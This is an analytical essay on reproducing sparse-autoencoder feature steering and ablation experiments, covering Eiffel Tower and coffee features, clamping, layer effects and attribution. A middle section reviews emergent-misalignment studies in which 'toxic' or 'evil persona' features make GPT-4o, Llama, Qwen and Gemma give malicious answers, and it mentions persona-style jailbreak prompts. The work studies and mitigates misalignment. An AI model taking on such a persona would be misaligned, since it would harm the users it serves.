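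Louapre also ran the unsteered model with a system prompt that included "You must always include a reference to The Eiffel Tower in every response". This prompted model did better than the steered one on every measure, with an average fluency grade of 1.55 and a harmonic mean of 1.67. The grading favors the prompt, which asks for exactly what the concept grade rewards. Louapre remarks that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower to meet a requirement instead of working it in naturally. Golden Gate Claude went further and identified itself as the bridge, but that earns no extra credit under this grading. Still, if the goal is an assistant that answers the question and mentions the tower, prompting worked far better than steering.

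The figure of 0.44 looks too low at first. Putting the three average grades into the formula gives

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{1.03} + \frac{1}{1.35} + \frac{1}{0.78}} \approx 1.0$$

The difference arises because Louapre computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Suppose half the answers are clean but never mention the tower (0, 2, 2), and the other half are about the tower but broken (2, 1, 0). The average grades are then 1, 1.5 and 1, similar to the real ones, and their harmonic mean is 1.1. But every answer has a grade of 0, which makes its harmonic mean 0, so the average of the per-answer scores is also 0.

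The real answers were not that bad, but many failed in one of these ways. An answer without a zero grade scores between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.44 means that between 22% and 44% of the answers had no zero, and at least 56% got a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency. By the same reasoning, at most 17% of the prompted model's answers got a zero. These shares are easier to interpret than the harmonic mean, and a rerun could report them with no extra work.

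### Clamping instead of adding

Anthropic clamped its features, so Louapre next switched from adding to clamping, at the same strength of 8.5. The concept grade and the use of the word "Eiffel" went up, and the other measures got no worse. *AxBench* had found the opposite on Google's Gemma models, and Louapre suggests that the difference in model or concept may explain the disagreement.

It is not obvious why clamping helped. It may prevent overshooting. When the model has just written "Eiffel", the feature is already active at up to 4.77, so adding 8.5 can bring it to about 13, well into the gibberish range, while a clamp holds it at 8.5. But preventing overshooting should mainly have improved fluency, and Louapre saw the improvement in the concept grade.

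Louapre suggests that other features may suppress the tower once steering has exaggerated it, and that clamping counteracts them. He proposes looking for such features in answers where the model backtracks, such as "I'm the Eiffel Tower. No, actually I'm not." But steering changes the vector after layer 15, so the clamp cannot undo suppression that happens in later layers. That suppression can change the layer 15 vectors for later tokens only through the words the model writes. Clamping could therefore counteract suppression only once it has affected the text, for example after the model has written "No".

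The code for the public demonstration offers a third explanation. Hugging Face's *eiffel-tower-llama-demo* lets anyone chat with the steered model, and its steering vectors fit in a file of 135 kilobytes. The option that the Hugging Face code calls clamping does not use the SAE's encoder. With $v$ as the feature's direction at length one, it computes

$$x' = x + (\alpha - v \cdot x)\, v$$

Like projective steering, the demonstration's version of clamping replaces the vector's existing component along the direction with $\alpha$. Anthropic's clamp subtracts only the feature's own activation. Suppose the feature is inactive and the vector has a component of −2 along the direction. Adding 8.5 and using Anthropic's clamp both give a component of 6.5, while the demonstration's version gives 8.5. In the sweep, a difference of 2 in this range noticeably changed the concept grade.

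If Louapre used the same operation in his scored runs, his improvement may come from stronger steering at some tokens, and it would be weak evidence about the clamp that Anthropic used. Recording $v \cdot x$ before steering would show how large this effect is. One could also compare both versions of the clamp on the same prompts.

### Sampling settings and more features

Since much of the damage was repetition, Louapre kept the clamp, lowered the temperature to 0.5 and added a repetition penalty of 1.1. Repetition fell and fluency improved, with no loss in the other grades. He changed both settings at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

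*AxBench* rejects a repetition penalty as "not the fairest setting" because ordinary users seldom change it. In a rerun, the penalty is reasonable if the goal is to build a chatbot that talks about the Eiffel Tower, but not if the goal is to measure how much damage steering does. Either way, the prompted model should get the same settings as the steered model.

The concept grade was still well below 2, so Louapre tried steering several features together. He had found 19 Eiffel Tower features across the seven layers, after discarding those that were about Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general, or that responded only to fragments such as "iff". He kept the eight in the middle layers (11, 15, 19 and 23), where he expected to find abstract concepts.

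Eight features need eight strengths. Trying ten values for each would take 100 million combinations, and every trial means generating an answer and paying for three judge calls. Louapre used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next combination. The harmonic mean is often zero and then gives no hint about which way to go. In those cases he applied a small penalty based on the cheaper measures:

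$$\text{cost} = |S - 1.2| + 3R$$

Here $S$ is surprise and $R$ is repetition. The search ran once with two features, from layers 15 and 19, and once with all eight.

Both runs did only marginally better than clamping one feature. Fluency and instruction improved a little, and the concept grade dropped slightly. The choice of score may have encouraged this trade-off, because the fluency and instruction grades have a correlation of 0.8, so a change that makes the text cleaner improves two of the three terms.

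Louapre offers two explanations for the small gain. The search may have missed the best combination because its target is so noisy, or the features may be redundant, so that steering one already activates the rest. He noticed that the features at layers 15 and 19 share several of their top passages, which fits the second explanation. Steering only the layer 15 feature and measuring how the layer 19 feature's activation changes would test this directly.

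He shows the effects of all these refinements in bar charts without printing the values, but a remark in his list of open questions gives a rough idea of their size. He mentions that about 20% of prompts still get a zero on at least one grade. This can't refer to plain additive steering, where the share was at least 56%, so it presumably describes one of the refined versions. If so, that version's harmonic mean was at least 0.8, which would be almost double the original 0.44 but possibly still less than half of the prompted model's 1.67.

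### Why Claude tolerated higher strengths

Anthropic clamped its Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, while Louapre got his best results with the Eiffel Tower feature at 1.8 times its maximum. He found that strengths above 20, or about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish, and he says it is unclear how Anthropic could go so high. Several explanations are possible, and nobody has published a test that distinguishes between them.

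**Units.** By the conversion in the previous section, the two clamps could have moved the vector by a similar fraction of its length if the bridge feature's maximum was small. Anthropic's larger dictionary makes this plausible, because if several of its eleven San Francisco features jointly represent a landmark, each may need to contribute less. If the tower feature's true maximum is above the recorded maximum of 4.77, the gap widens, because the best strength is then an even smaller multiple of the maximum.

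Anthropic could choose from about 12 million live features, while Louapre found one clear candidate at layer 15. He selected it by the texts that activate it, which does not guarantee that its direction is good for steering. His article reports a full sweep of steering strengths for this feature only. Repeating the sweep for each of the other seven middle-layer features would show whether any of them tolerate higher strengths. This would take little compute and no access to Claude.

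Claude 3 Sonnet is presumably much larger than an 8-billion-parameter model, and a larger model may recover better from a large change to its activations. Directions also tend to overlap less when activation vectors have more entries, so steering along one disturbs the others less. For random directions, the typical overlap is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of entries. Going from the 4,096 entries of the small Llama to the 8,192 of a 70-billion-parameter Llama would reduce it by about 30%, which seems too little to explain a fivefold difference by itself.

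Outsiders could test the effect of model size by running the same sweep on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, with strengths expressed as fractions of the vector's length. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has released dictionaries for both models. In a demonstration on the larger model, Goodfire asked about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the strength of a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude gave each answer a single rating from 0 to 100 for being both coherent and pirate-like. This is the right kind of sweep, but it uses only one question, and the rating doesn't show whether a poor answer was incoherent or not pirate-like enough.

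Some of the difference may also come from how people judged the two models. Anthropic did not publish fluency or instruction grades for Golden Gate Claude. The model clearly did not collapse into loops during its day online, so its clamp was within some usable range. A recipe with the bridge in its steps might get a 1 for instruction, but visitors who came for the bridge were unlikely to mind.

### Other attempts at the demonstration

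Open Concept Steering, another project inspired by Golden Gate Claude, set out to build an open library for training dictionaries and steering with them, starting with the fully open model OLMo 2. Its page listed the library's features under the heading "Coming soon!". A month after Louapre's article, Google DeepMind (2025) illustrated its new Gemma dictionaries with a model that talks like a pirate when asked about its preferences. That example activates a set of features rather than one and shows a single answer.

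*Model Steering*, an undated teaching notebook that cites Louapre, uses a San Francisco feature, which is closer to the original landmark. It steers Google's small Gemma 2B model through Neuronpedia. The unsteered model completes "The most iconic structure on Earth is" with the Great Pyramid of Giza, and the steered model completes it with the Golden Gate Bridge. The prompt almost requires a landmark as the answer, so this is a much easier test than a question about business ideas.

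The notebook's own attempts at steering fail. In one, the code takes a direction from a dictionary for layer 1 of GPT-2 and adds it at layer 8, where that direction may not mean anything. The code then prints the model's best guess for the next token after each token of the prompt, rather than a continuation of the text. The result, ". been seen to a of", looks like severe damage, but this kind of output would look like nonsense even without steering. A comment in the code reads "This does not work!", but you can't tell from this output whether the steering did anything.

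Google's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, an open model, include a candidate feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself. Neuronpedia shows several labels for it, written by different language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the feature as references to the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, while GPT-4o mini described it as references to the word "Golden", particularly in connection with awards. Steering would help to decide between these labels, since a model with this feature turned up might talk about the bridge or about awards such as the Golden Globes.

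## Rerunning steering across other features, layers and models

Louapre tested a single landmark feature, which can't show whether steering works in general. Ronge and colleagues steered many kinds of features on Llama 3.1 8B and printed a few example outputs for each. Researchers at OpenAI steered features linked to one kind of behavior in GPT-4o. Others then ran similar experiments on four open models and scored every answer.

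### Coffee, sadness and lists

Ronge and colleagues used one Llama Scope dictionary for each of the model's 32 layers, each with about 33,000 features. Their main example is a layer 18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". They first ran a paragraph about a café through the model in English, German and Japanese. The feature activated on words like "coffee" and "espresso" in all three languages, though it missed some specialist terms, such as "ristretto".

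Next they tested how specific the feature was, using the four levels from Anthropic's rating of the bridge feature. They wrote four sentences for each level, about quantum physics (level 0), bistros (level 1), a macchiato (level 2) and a creamy cappuccino (level 3). Both the highest activation and the average nonzero activation rose with each level.

This test is weaker than Anthropic's, which rated texts that had already activated the feature. The sixteen sentences here were written to fit the four levels, so they can show that coffee activates the feature but are unlikely to show what else does.

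They also steered with the coffee feature and several others. The table shows some of the successes. As explained earlier, the coefficients probably multiply the feature's direction.

| Feature label | Layer | Coefficient | Prompt | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 18 | 2 | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita | Coffee |
| Regret, mourning and sadness | 17 | 10 | "The best thing that ever happened to me was" | Meeting a partner | Going blind |
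| "Would have" and similar phrases | 19 | 15 in the text, 10 in the appendix | "Photosynthesis is characterized by" | Plain description | Description full of hypotheticals |
| Lists | 16 | 5 | "Let us talk about" | Choosing a web design company | The same topic, with "a list of tips" |

The same list feature, at a coefficient of 15, produced the photosynthesis list mentioned earlier.

We can compare these strengths by dividing each one by the length of the activation vector, which is roughly the layer number, according to a rule of thumb from the chat version of this model. If the directions have length one, the coffee feature needed about 0.1 times the vector's length, sadness about 0.6 and the photosynthesis list about 0.9. The prompts may explain much of this gap, since "My favorite drink is" already calls for a drink.

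### Outputs that don't match the label

Steering with the only tennis feature in layer 16 produced a stranger result. The unsteered model continued "My favorite sport is" with baseball. At a steering coefficient of 1, it wrote about soccer and basketball. It wrote about tennis, Serena Williams and Roger Federer only at a coefficient of 2. Ronge and colleagues ask why steering toward tennis should produce soccer first.

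Soccer may simply be another answer that the model sometimes gives. Their paper prints two different unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is", although they report fixing the random seed. Both start with a margarita and a mojito, but one continues with mojito recipes and the other with memories of friends and family. Weak steering with various coffee features often gives one of the same two continuations, so small numerical differences can evidently change the text without any feature having a meaningful effect. Measuring the probabilities of "baseball", "soccer" and "tennis" as the next word at each coefficient would settle the question without sampling any text. If the probability of "tennis" rises steadily as the coefficient goes from 0 to 2, the feature is working as labeled and a coefficient of 1 is just too weak.

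Other failures are harder to attribute to chance:

- **Coffee and health.** A layer 15 feature for the effects of coffee on health changed the favorite drink to coffee at 5. At 6 and 8 the model first named hot tea and only then mentioned coffee, and at 8 its grammar began to fail. The usable range is therefore narrow.
- **Pigeons.** With a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", the model's example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin. It was still a robin at 2, 5 and 10, and no pigeon appeared.
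- **Morocco.** At 10, a Morocco feature changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco. At 15, with the prompt "My day starts", the model used the word "morning" three times in a few sentences and never mentioned Morocco.

The Morocco feature also activates on words such as "morsel" and "morals", so it seems to respond to the letters "mor" rather than to the country. Testing it only on geography questions would have made both the label and the steering look correct.

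Some labels are wrong in a way that isn't clear from the label alone but would show up on even a short text. For example, a layer 15 feature labeled as mentions of climate change is active on 97% of all tokens, so it can't represent climate change.

### Five coffee features in one layer

Over 150 features across the 32 layers have "coffee" in their labels, five of them in layer 18. To test whether the labels distinguish these five, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the feature about wine and coffee and "Latte art" for the feature about café culture. If the labels were informative, each feature should be the most active of the five on the terms chosen for it. After the activations were rescaled, this was true of only two features.

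The test is unsuitable for at least one of them. The wine and coffee feature activates mainly after phrases like "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" alone, so a list of isolated terms was bound to miss it. Its label is still misleading because it mentions the drinks but not the phrasing.

Steering distinguishes the five features better than the activation test does. Ronge and colleagues' appendix gives the model's continuations of "My favorite drink is" for each feature at several steering coefficients.

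| Feature label (shortened) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Margarita | Cold water | Wine | Wine, garbled |
| Coffee and related terms | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Garbled text about beans and machines |
| Coffee-related experiences | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee, still fluent |
| Cafés and coffee culture | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee | Coffee with a laptop at a café |
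| Coffee and its cultural significance | Margarita | Coffee, then tea | A made-up drink with tea leaves | Strings of tea grades |

The café feature's output matches its label, and so does the wine feature's at high strength. The "cultural significance" feature appears to be mostly about the tea trade. At strength 30, its output is largely words like "orthodox", "estate" and "leaf", which are used to grade and sell tea. So the features do differ, but the labels aren't a reliable guide to how. This supports Ronge and colleagues' recommendation to judge a feature by its effect on the output before relying on a description of what activates it.

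It also shows that testing only one steering strength can be misleading. At strength 2, three of the five features look identical and the other two seem to do nothing.

### Early, middle and late layers

Ronge and colleagues report that steering worked best in the middle layers. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers tended to have little effect. They describe this as a qualitative impression, without a systematic count.

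Their clearest evidence comes from three features, all labeled "references to coffee", in layers 6, 19 and 29. The table shows how each one changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is". The numbers in brackets are estimates of the displacement as a multiple of the vector's length, using the same rule of thumb as before.

| Coefficient | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee (0.3) | Margarita (0.1) | Margarita (0.1) |
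| 5 | Loops of "coffee" (0.8) | Coffee (0.3) | Margarita (0.2) |
| 10 | Broken (1.7) | Coffee (0.5) | Coffee (0.3) |
| 20 | Broken (3.3) | Coffee, slightly odd (1.1) | Coffee (0.7) |
| 30 | Broken (5) | Broken (1.6) | Coffee (1.0) |
| 50 | Broken (8.3) | Broken (2.6) | Broken (1.7) |

Each row shows the pattern that Ronge and colleagues describe. At a coefficient of 5, steering produces chaotic output in layer 6, works in layer 19 and does nothing in layer 29. But the same coefficient is a much larger intervention in layer 6 than in layer 29, because the activation vector grows as it passes through the model. Coffee first appears when the intervention is about 0.3 times the vector's length in all three layers, and the output breaks down somewhere between 1 and 1.7 times its length in both layers 19 and 29.

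The units may therefore explain part of the layer pattern. Layer 6 still looks more fragile, since it breaks at 0.8 and the later layers do not. A fair comparison would set the strength as a fraction of the vector's length in every layer. It would also include values between 2 and 5 for layer 6, because any usable range would have to lie there.

The late feature may also simply make words containing "coff" more likely, because it activates on those letters, even in "coffin", and is close to the output. That is enough to make the model name a favorite drink, but it might not be enough to change a subject or an attitude.

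### Do a few failures matter?

Ronge and colleagues do not estimate how often steering fails because, they say, they lacked the resources for a representative test. They argue that if the method is to be considered for safety-critical uses, "even a few easily detectable shortcomings are cause for concern". Because dictionaries are so large, operators have to rely on automatic labels and then on steering to catch the labels' mistakes. If both can go wrong in ways that the label doesn't reveal, operators have no way left to catch the errors.

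They compare the situation to medicine, where regulators approve drugs on evidence about patients' outcomes without requiring a full explanation of how the drugs work. A defender of steering could use the same comparison. Regulators approve one drug at a particular dose, and the many compounds that fail don't count against it. An operator would similarly choose one feature, calibrate its strength and test it before relying on it. On this view, a strength of 1 would be too low for the tennis feature, and the Morocco feature would fail testing. A larger dictionary might also have separate features for the country and the letters.

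This is a good answer to the claim that some features fail, but accepting it means giving up the idea that an operator can pick a feature by its label and expect it to work. It also requires trials, and one or two outputs per feature are too few, whether they are successes or failures. A model developer would need to know how often a feature produces the intended change across many prompts, and how often a feature that looked right on the test prompts goes wrong on others.

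### OpenAI's persona features

The second line of work does report rates. It concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They proceeded as follows:

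1. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from its original training data.
2. They ran GPT-4o before and after the harmful training on 44 prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features at one fixed strength.
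4. For the features that produced the most misalignment, they adjusted the strength separately, keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%.

This left ten features. The steering was additive and applied to every token, with strengths given relative to the activation vector's typical length. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it merely expressed a desire for more power.

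Wang and colleagues call the strongest feature the "toxic persona". The passages that activate it most strongly are mostly quotes from morally questionable characters, and it also activates on prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving the model a new character to play. Turning the feature up made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. Turning it down in the misaligned versions of GPT-4o made them less misaligned. Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

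On a broader set of prompts, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but did not increase factual errors, whereas a "sarcasm/satire" feature did produce factual errors. These distinct patterns are better evidence for the labels than a single misalignment score, since general damage to the model would probably not produce them.

However, the selection probably exaggerates the effects, because choosing the best ten of a thousand features on 44 prompts favors features that happen to do well on those prompts. The reductions in the misaligned models are a partly independent check, because the main filter was how strongly a feature caused misalignment in the original model. Wang and colleagues also point out that this was an easy case, because they already knew which behavior to look for, a grader could detect it, and they could compare the model before and after a short period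 of training.

OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that turning up some of the features whose activation fell during the harmful training can also restore the misaligned models. The steering strength was fixed at 0.4 times the median length of the activation vector, close to the 0.57 that worked best for the Eiffel Tower. Strengths in this range seem to work for quite different features and models.

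### The same features in open models

Around the same time, Arditi and Chen were doing similar work on two open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They stopped when they learned of OpenAI's project and published their early results as a partial replication, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025). They had trained their own dictionaries of about 131,000 features and made both models misaligned by training them on bad medical advice.

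To find candidate features, they subtracted the original model's average activation from the misaligned model's at the last token before the answer, and kept the 200 features whose directions were most similar to the difference. They then steered the original model with each feature while it answered 32 two-option questions, such as whether to keep a lost wallet, and measured how much the probability of the bad option changed. This test takes little compute, but a feature that only makes the model more likely to answer "A" could score well. The largest effects were in layers 7 to 11 of Llama's 32 layers and layers 11 to 15 of Qwen's 28.

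Arditi and Chen selected ten features per model. When they increased an "evil persona" feature in Llama, its response to a prompt offering one wish was a nuclear meltdown. When they increased a "nonsense" feature, the model's advice on making a quick buck began with folding a paper clip 17 times. Setting all ten features to zero in the misaligned models substantially reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it, and did not make the answers incoherent.

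The ten features also became stronger in models trained on good medical advice, though less so, which complicates their explanation. Arditi and Chen suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses these features and that any further training brings them back a little. When they repeated the harmful training with three random seeds, all ten Llama features were in the top 200 every time, as were five of the ten Qwen features.

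### Rates on four models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest version of the experiment. They added two Google models to the two that Arditi and Chen used. For each model, they found the features that harmful training had strengthened most, read their labels and picked about 30 that looked relevant. They then steered the well-behaved versions additively at every token.

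Each rate comes from eight open-ended questions with 30 answers each. GPT-4o mini graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The steering rates are for the best feature at its best strength, with at most 10% incoherent answers.

| Model | Main layer | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Best rate from steering | Highest rate from harmful training |
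|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 of 62 | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 of 42 | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 32 | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15 of 28 | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Without steering, the well-behaved versions gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time, so the steering effects are large. The Gemma 3 feature responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. When this feature was turned up, the model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes adding that they were hypothetical.

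Across all four models, 25 of the 126 features (20%) worked. That is a discouraging rate for steering by label, since the features had been chosen because harmful training strengthened them and their labels sounded relevant. The labels did help, though. For the three smaller models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features from the same strengthened group. These produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features. Steering in general therefore doesn't make these models malicious. The comparison leaves out Gemma 3, which had the most striking result.

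The Llama and Qwen experiments are close to a direct rerun, because Vetter and colleagues used the same models and dictionaries as Arditi and Chen. They used different harmful training data and averaged activations over whole prompts instead of reading one token. Even so, Arditi and Chen had already reported three of their four successful Llama features and one of their five Qwen features.

The best rates are probably somewhat too high, because Vetter and colleagues chose the best feature and strength using the same eight questions they report results on. With so few questions, 62% could mean that most answers to every question were misaligned, or that nearly all answers to five questions were misaligned and the other three questions were unaffected. Reporting the rate for each question would distinguish these cases, and testing the chosen feature and strength on new questions would show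 how much the selection raised the rates.

Llama had the lowest share of successful features, 12%, compared with 31% for Gemma 3. Both Louapre and Ronge and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1 8B in their reruns, so part of their difficulty may be specific to that model. Size alone can't explain Llama's low share, because Gemma 2 is only slightly larger and did better. The models also differ in their dictionaries and layers, and no experiment has varied these one at a time.

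### Turning misalignment down

Vetter and colleagues also found that they could reduce misalignment either by turning down harmful features or by turning up features that harmful training had weakened. Turning up a feature for the assistant's description of its own role reduced Llama's misalignment after bad medical training from 23% to 1.7%, and turning up a feature for polite uncertainty reduced Gemma 2's from 28% to 1.3%. These results agree with OpenAI's findings in GPT-4o. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair, and neither method reduced the share of incoherent answers.

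Turning down the features that most strongly caused misalignment when turned up did not consistently reduce misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 across the three kinds of harmful training. Vetter and colleagues suggest that turning a feature down helps only if it is part of what made the model misbehave. Steering a feature upward can show that a model is able to produce a behavior through that feature, but not that it was doing so before steering.

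Directions found in one model may also have much less effect in another. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, took a persona direction from one Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its original training. About 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect carried over, but it was far smaller than the effects Vetter and colleagues got by finding features separately in each model.

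## Rerunning ablation and negative clamping

Turning a feature up shows that the model can produce a behavior through it. To learn whether the model relies on the feature, an experimenter has to remove it and see what the model can no longer do. "Turning the feature off" can mean any of at least three ways of removing it.

### Three operations

**Zeroing**, or ablation, is a clamp to zero. It subtracts the feature's own contribution and nothing else:

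$$x' = x - f_i(x)\, d_i$$

**Negative clamping** sets the activation to $-c$, where $c$ is a positive number:

$$x' = x - (f_i(x) + c)\, d_i$$

The encoder never outputs a negative activation. As Templeton and colleagues explain, a negative clamp simply contributes a negative multiple of the feature's direction.

**Projection** ignores the encoder and removes whatever part of the vector lies along the feature's direction:

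$$x' = x - \frac{d_i \cdot x}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

The "clamp" in Hugging Face's Eiffel Tower demonstration turns into this operation if its strength is zero.

A made-up example shows how they differ. Suppose the activation vector has two entries and the dictionary has one feature, with direction (1, 0). The feature's activation is the first entry minus 1, or zero if that difference is negative, and the decoder has no bias. At a token with the vector (5, 2), the activation is 4, the copy is (4, 0), and the leftover error is (1, 2). At a token with the vector (1, 2), the feature is inactive and the whole vector is error.

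| Operation | Active token, (5, 2) | Inactive token, (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Projection | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Clamping to −8 | (−7, 2) | (−7, 2) |
| Clamping to −8 only where active | (−7, 2) | (1, 2) |

At the active token, zeroing moves the vector by 4, projection by 5 and the negative clamp by 12. Zeroing leaves only the error, which still has a component of 1 along the feature's direction. This remainder may belong to the concept, because dictionaries like Anthropic's understate activations and leave part of each concept in the error. In that case, zeroing removes too little. The remainder may also come from something unrelated that overlaps with the direction, in which case projection removes too much.

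The last row of the table is a conditional clamp, which, unlike Anthropic's, leaves a token alone unless the feature is already active there.

### Why zeroing often does little

Ablating a feature often changes nothing because the feature is inactive and $f_i(x)$ is already zero. The Eiffel Tower feature was active on 0.007% of tokens, so zeroing it would have no effect in almost any conversation. Even a prompt that leads the model to name a concept may not activate the feature before the model names it. Anyone rerunning an ablation should therefore record the feature's activation at every token of the prompt before drawing conclusions from a weak effect.

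Other features may also carry the same concept. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features in a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, several of which respond to the same terms. If two features contribute equally along the same direction, zeroing one leaves half the signal, which may be enough to produce the same answer. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between those tokens. If "coffee" leads its only rival by 5, the model picks it 99.3% of the time. If zeroing one feature halves that lead, the model still picks "coffee" 92% of the time, so someone who reads only the answers would probably conclude that the feature does nothing.

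Finally, editing features leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. With Anthropic's dictionaries, the error could hold up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations. Because variance is a squared quantity, an error that large is about 59% as long as the activation vector, measured from its average. If the dictionary has no feature for part of a concept, that part remains in the error, and zeroing features cannot remove it.

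Zeroing every active feature at every token at once would test for this. If the model still gives the right answer, the information must have come from the error, because the later layers receive nothing else about the prompt. However, removing so much will probably make the output incoherent, and an incoherent answer would not show where the information was.

### Anthropic's ablation experiments

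Templeton and colleagues avoided the problem of inactive features by zeroing only active ones, one token position at a time. They measured how far the logit of the expected next word fell relative to that of a chosen alternative, so they could detect partial effects even when the answer did not change.

The procedure is slow, because each ablation needs its own run of the model. With 300 active features per token, a 15-token prompt would take 4,500 runs. Templeton and colleagues therefore also computed a cheaper estimate, called attribution:

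$$A_i = f_i(x)\; d_i \cdot \nabla_x(\ell_a - \ell_b)$$

Here $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the logits of the expected word and the alternative, and the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the rate at which their difference changes with each entry of $x$. Zeroing feature $i$ changes $x$ by $-f_i(x)\, d_i$, so $A_i$ is what the drop in the logit difference would be if the effect were proportional to the size of the change. Computing $A_i$ for every feature takes only one forward and one backward pass.

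The estimate worked well on the two prompts they checked in full. Attribution correlated at about 0.81 with the measured ablation effects, while the features' activations correlated at only 0.12. Squaring these correlations shows that attribution accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in ablation effects and activation for about 1%. Activation's weak correlation with ablation effects is one of Ronge and colleagues' reasons for judging features by their effect on the output.

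One of the two prompts was the earlier question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played. Eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest ablation effect. The Lakers and California features ranked only 70th and 97th by activation.

The other prompt was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', with "sad" as the expected word and "happy" as the alternative. Two features had the largest effect. One responds to people who want time to themselves and was active from the word "alone" onward. The other responds to sadness and was active on "John feels", before the model had named any emotion. Templeton and colleagues infer that the model had already partly worked out John's mood by the middle layer but was still using his statement.

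A third prompt, used as a check, was about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, and the model should continue it with "Boston". The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. An equal effect on both questions could have meant that they were just features for the general subject, so the difference is better evidence that the model used them to find the state.

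These are still selected cases. Templeton and colleagues report that a different choice of alternative word can bring up features for trivia questions or places in general. They also report that on some other prompts, the most important features only reflected the input or the output, and they suspect that the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer, the only one their dictionaries covered.

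The experiments also rank features by their contribution to an answer, but the ranking doesn't show whether removing any one of them would make Claude answer "Albany". A similar rerun on an open model could report both the change in the logit difference and the new answer. It needs no judge model or sampled text, so it is among the Anthropic experiments that take the least compute to repeat, provided that the open model already knows the original answer.

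### What a negative clamp tests

Negative clamping can overcome some of the obstacles to zeroing. In the example with two coffee features, zeroing one leaves the other's contribution of 4 units along their shared direction. Clamping the first to −8 instead gives 4 − 8 = −4, which cancels the other feature's contribution and reverses the signal. Negative clamping also affects tokens where the feature was inactive, unless the clamp is conditional on the feature being active.

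Negative clamping is not a test of removal, because the later layers receive a value that the feature never takes naturally and may respond to that value itself. If the model then fails at a task, the clamp may have removed information the model needed, or it may have pushed the model toward a different answer.

The difference between ablation and negative clamping matters for Anthropic's code error feature. With the feature clamped to −5 times its maximum, Claude gave the output a faulty program would have produced without its bug. When Templeton and colleagues added an extra line prompt at the end of the input, Claude rewrote the program with the bug fixed. They call this result "somewhat delicate" because it depends on the details of the prompt. A failure to detect the bug could explain the first result but not the second, because Claude would have had no reason to fix a bug it hadn't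 detected. The negative value may have pushed Claude toward correct code. Running the same prompts with the feature set to zero would show how much of the effect comes from removal alone.

### Suppression in Llama

Ronge and colleagues tried to suppress concepts in Llama 3.1 8B with negative coefficients. The table shows their main examples.

| Feature label | Layer | Coefficient | Prompt (shortened) | Unsteered | Steered |
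|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee and related terms | 18 | −2 | Part of a Swedish breakfast, grown mainly in Brazil | "100% Arabica coffee" | "100% natural", then vitamins and protein |
| Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | 18 | −10 | "When doing chemical experiments" | Wear protective glasses | Pour out chemicals properly |
| Same feature | 18 | −10 | Settings that a photographer can adjust | They change the "exposure" | They change the "way a picture looks" |
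| References to coffee | 29 | −20 | Five people at a funeral "lowered the" | Coffin | Casket |

None of these coefficients is clearly an ablation. They probably multiply the feature's direction, in which case a coefficient of −2 subtracts twice that direction at every token. This would weaken the feature to 3 where its activation was 5, ablate it where its activation was 2, and clamp it to −2 where it was inactive.

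With the coffee feature at −2, the model stops mentioning coffee after a displacement of only about a tenth of the vector's length. This effect may not be specific to coffee, because small changes can easily alter this model's text. Both continuations begin with "100%" and diverge at the next word, and the steered one moves to an unnamed health product instead of another breakfast drink. Comparing the probability of "Arabica" after "100%" with this feature at −2 and with random features at −2 would show whether the suppression is specific to coffee.

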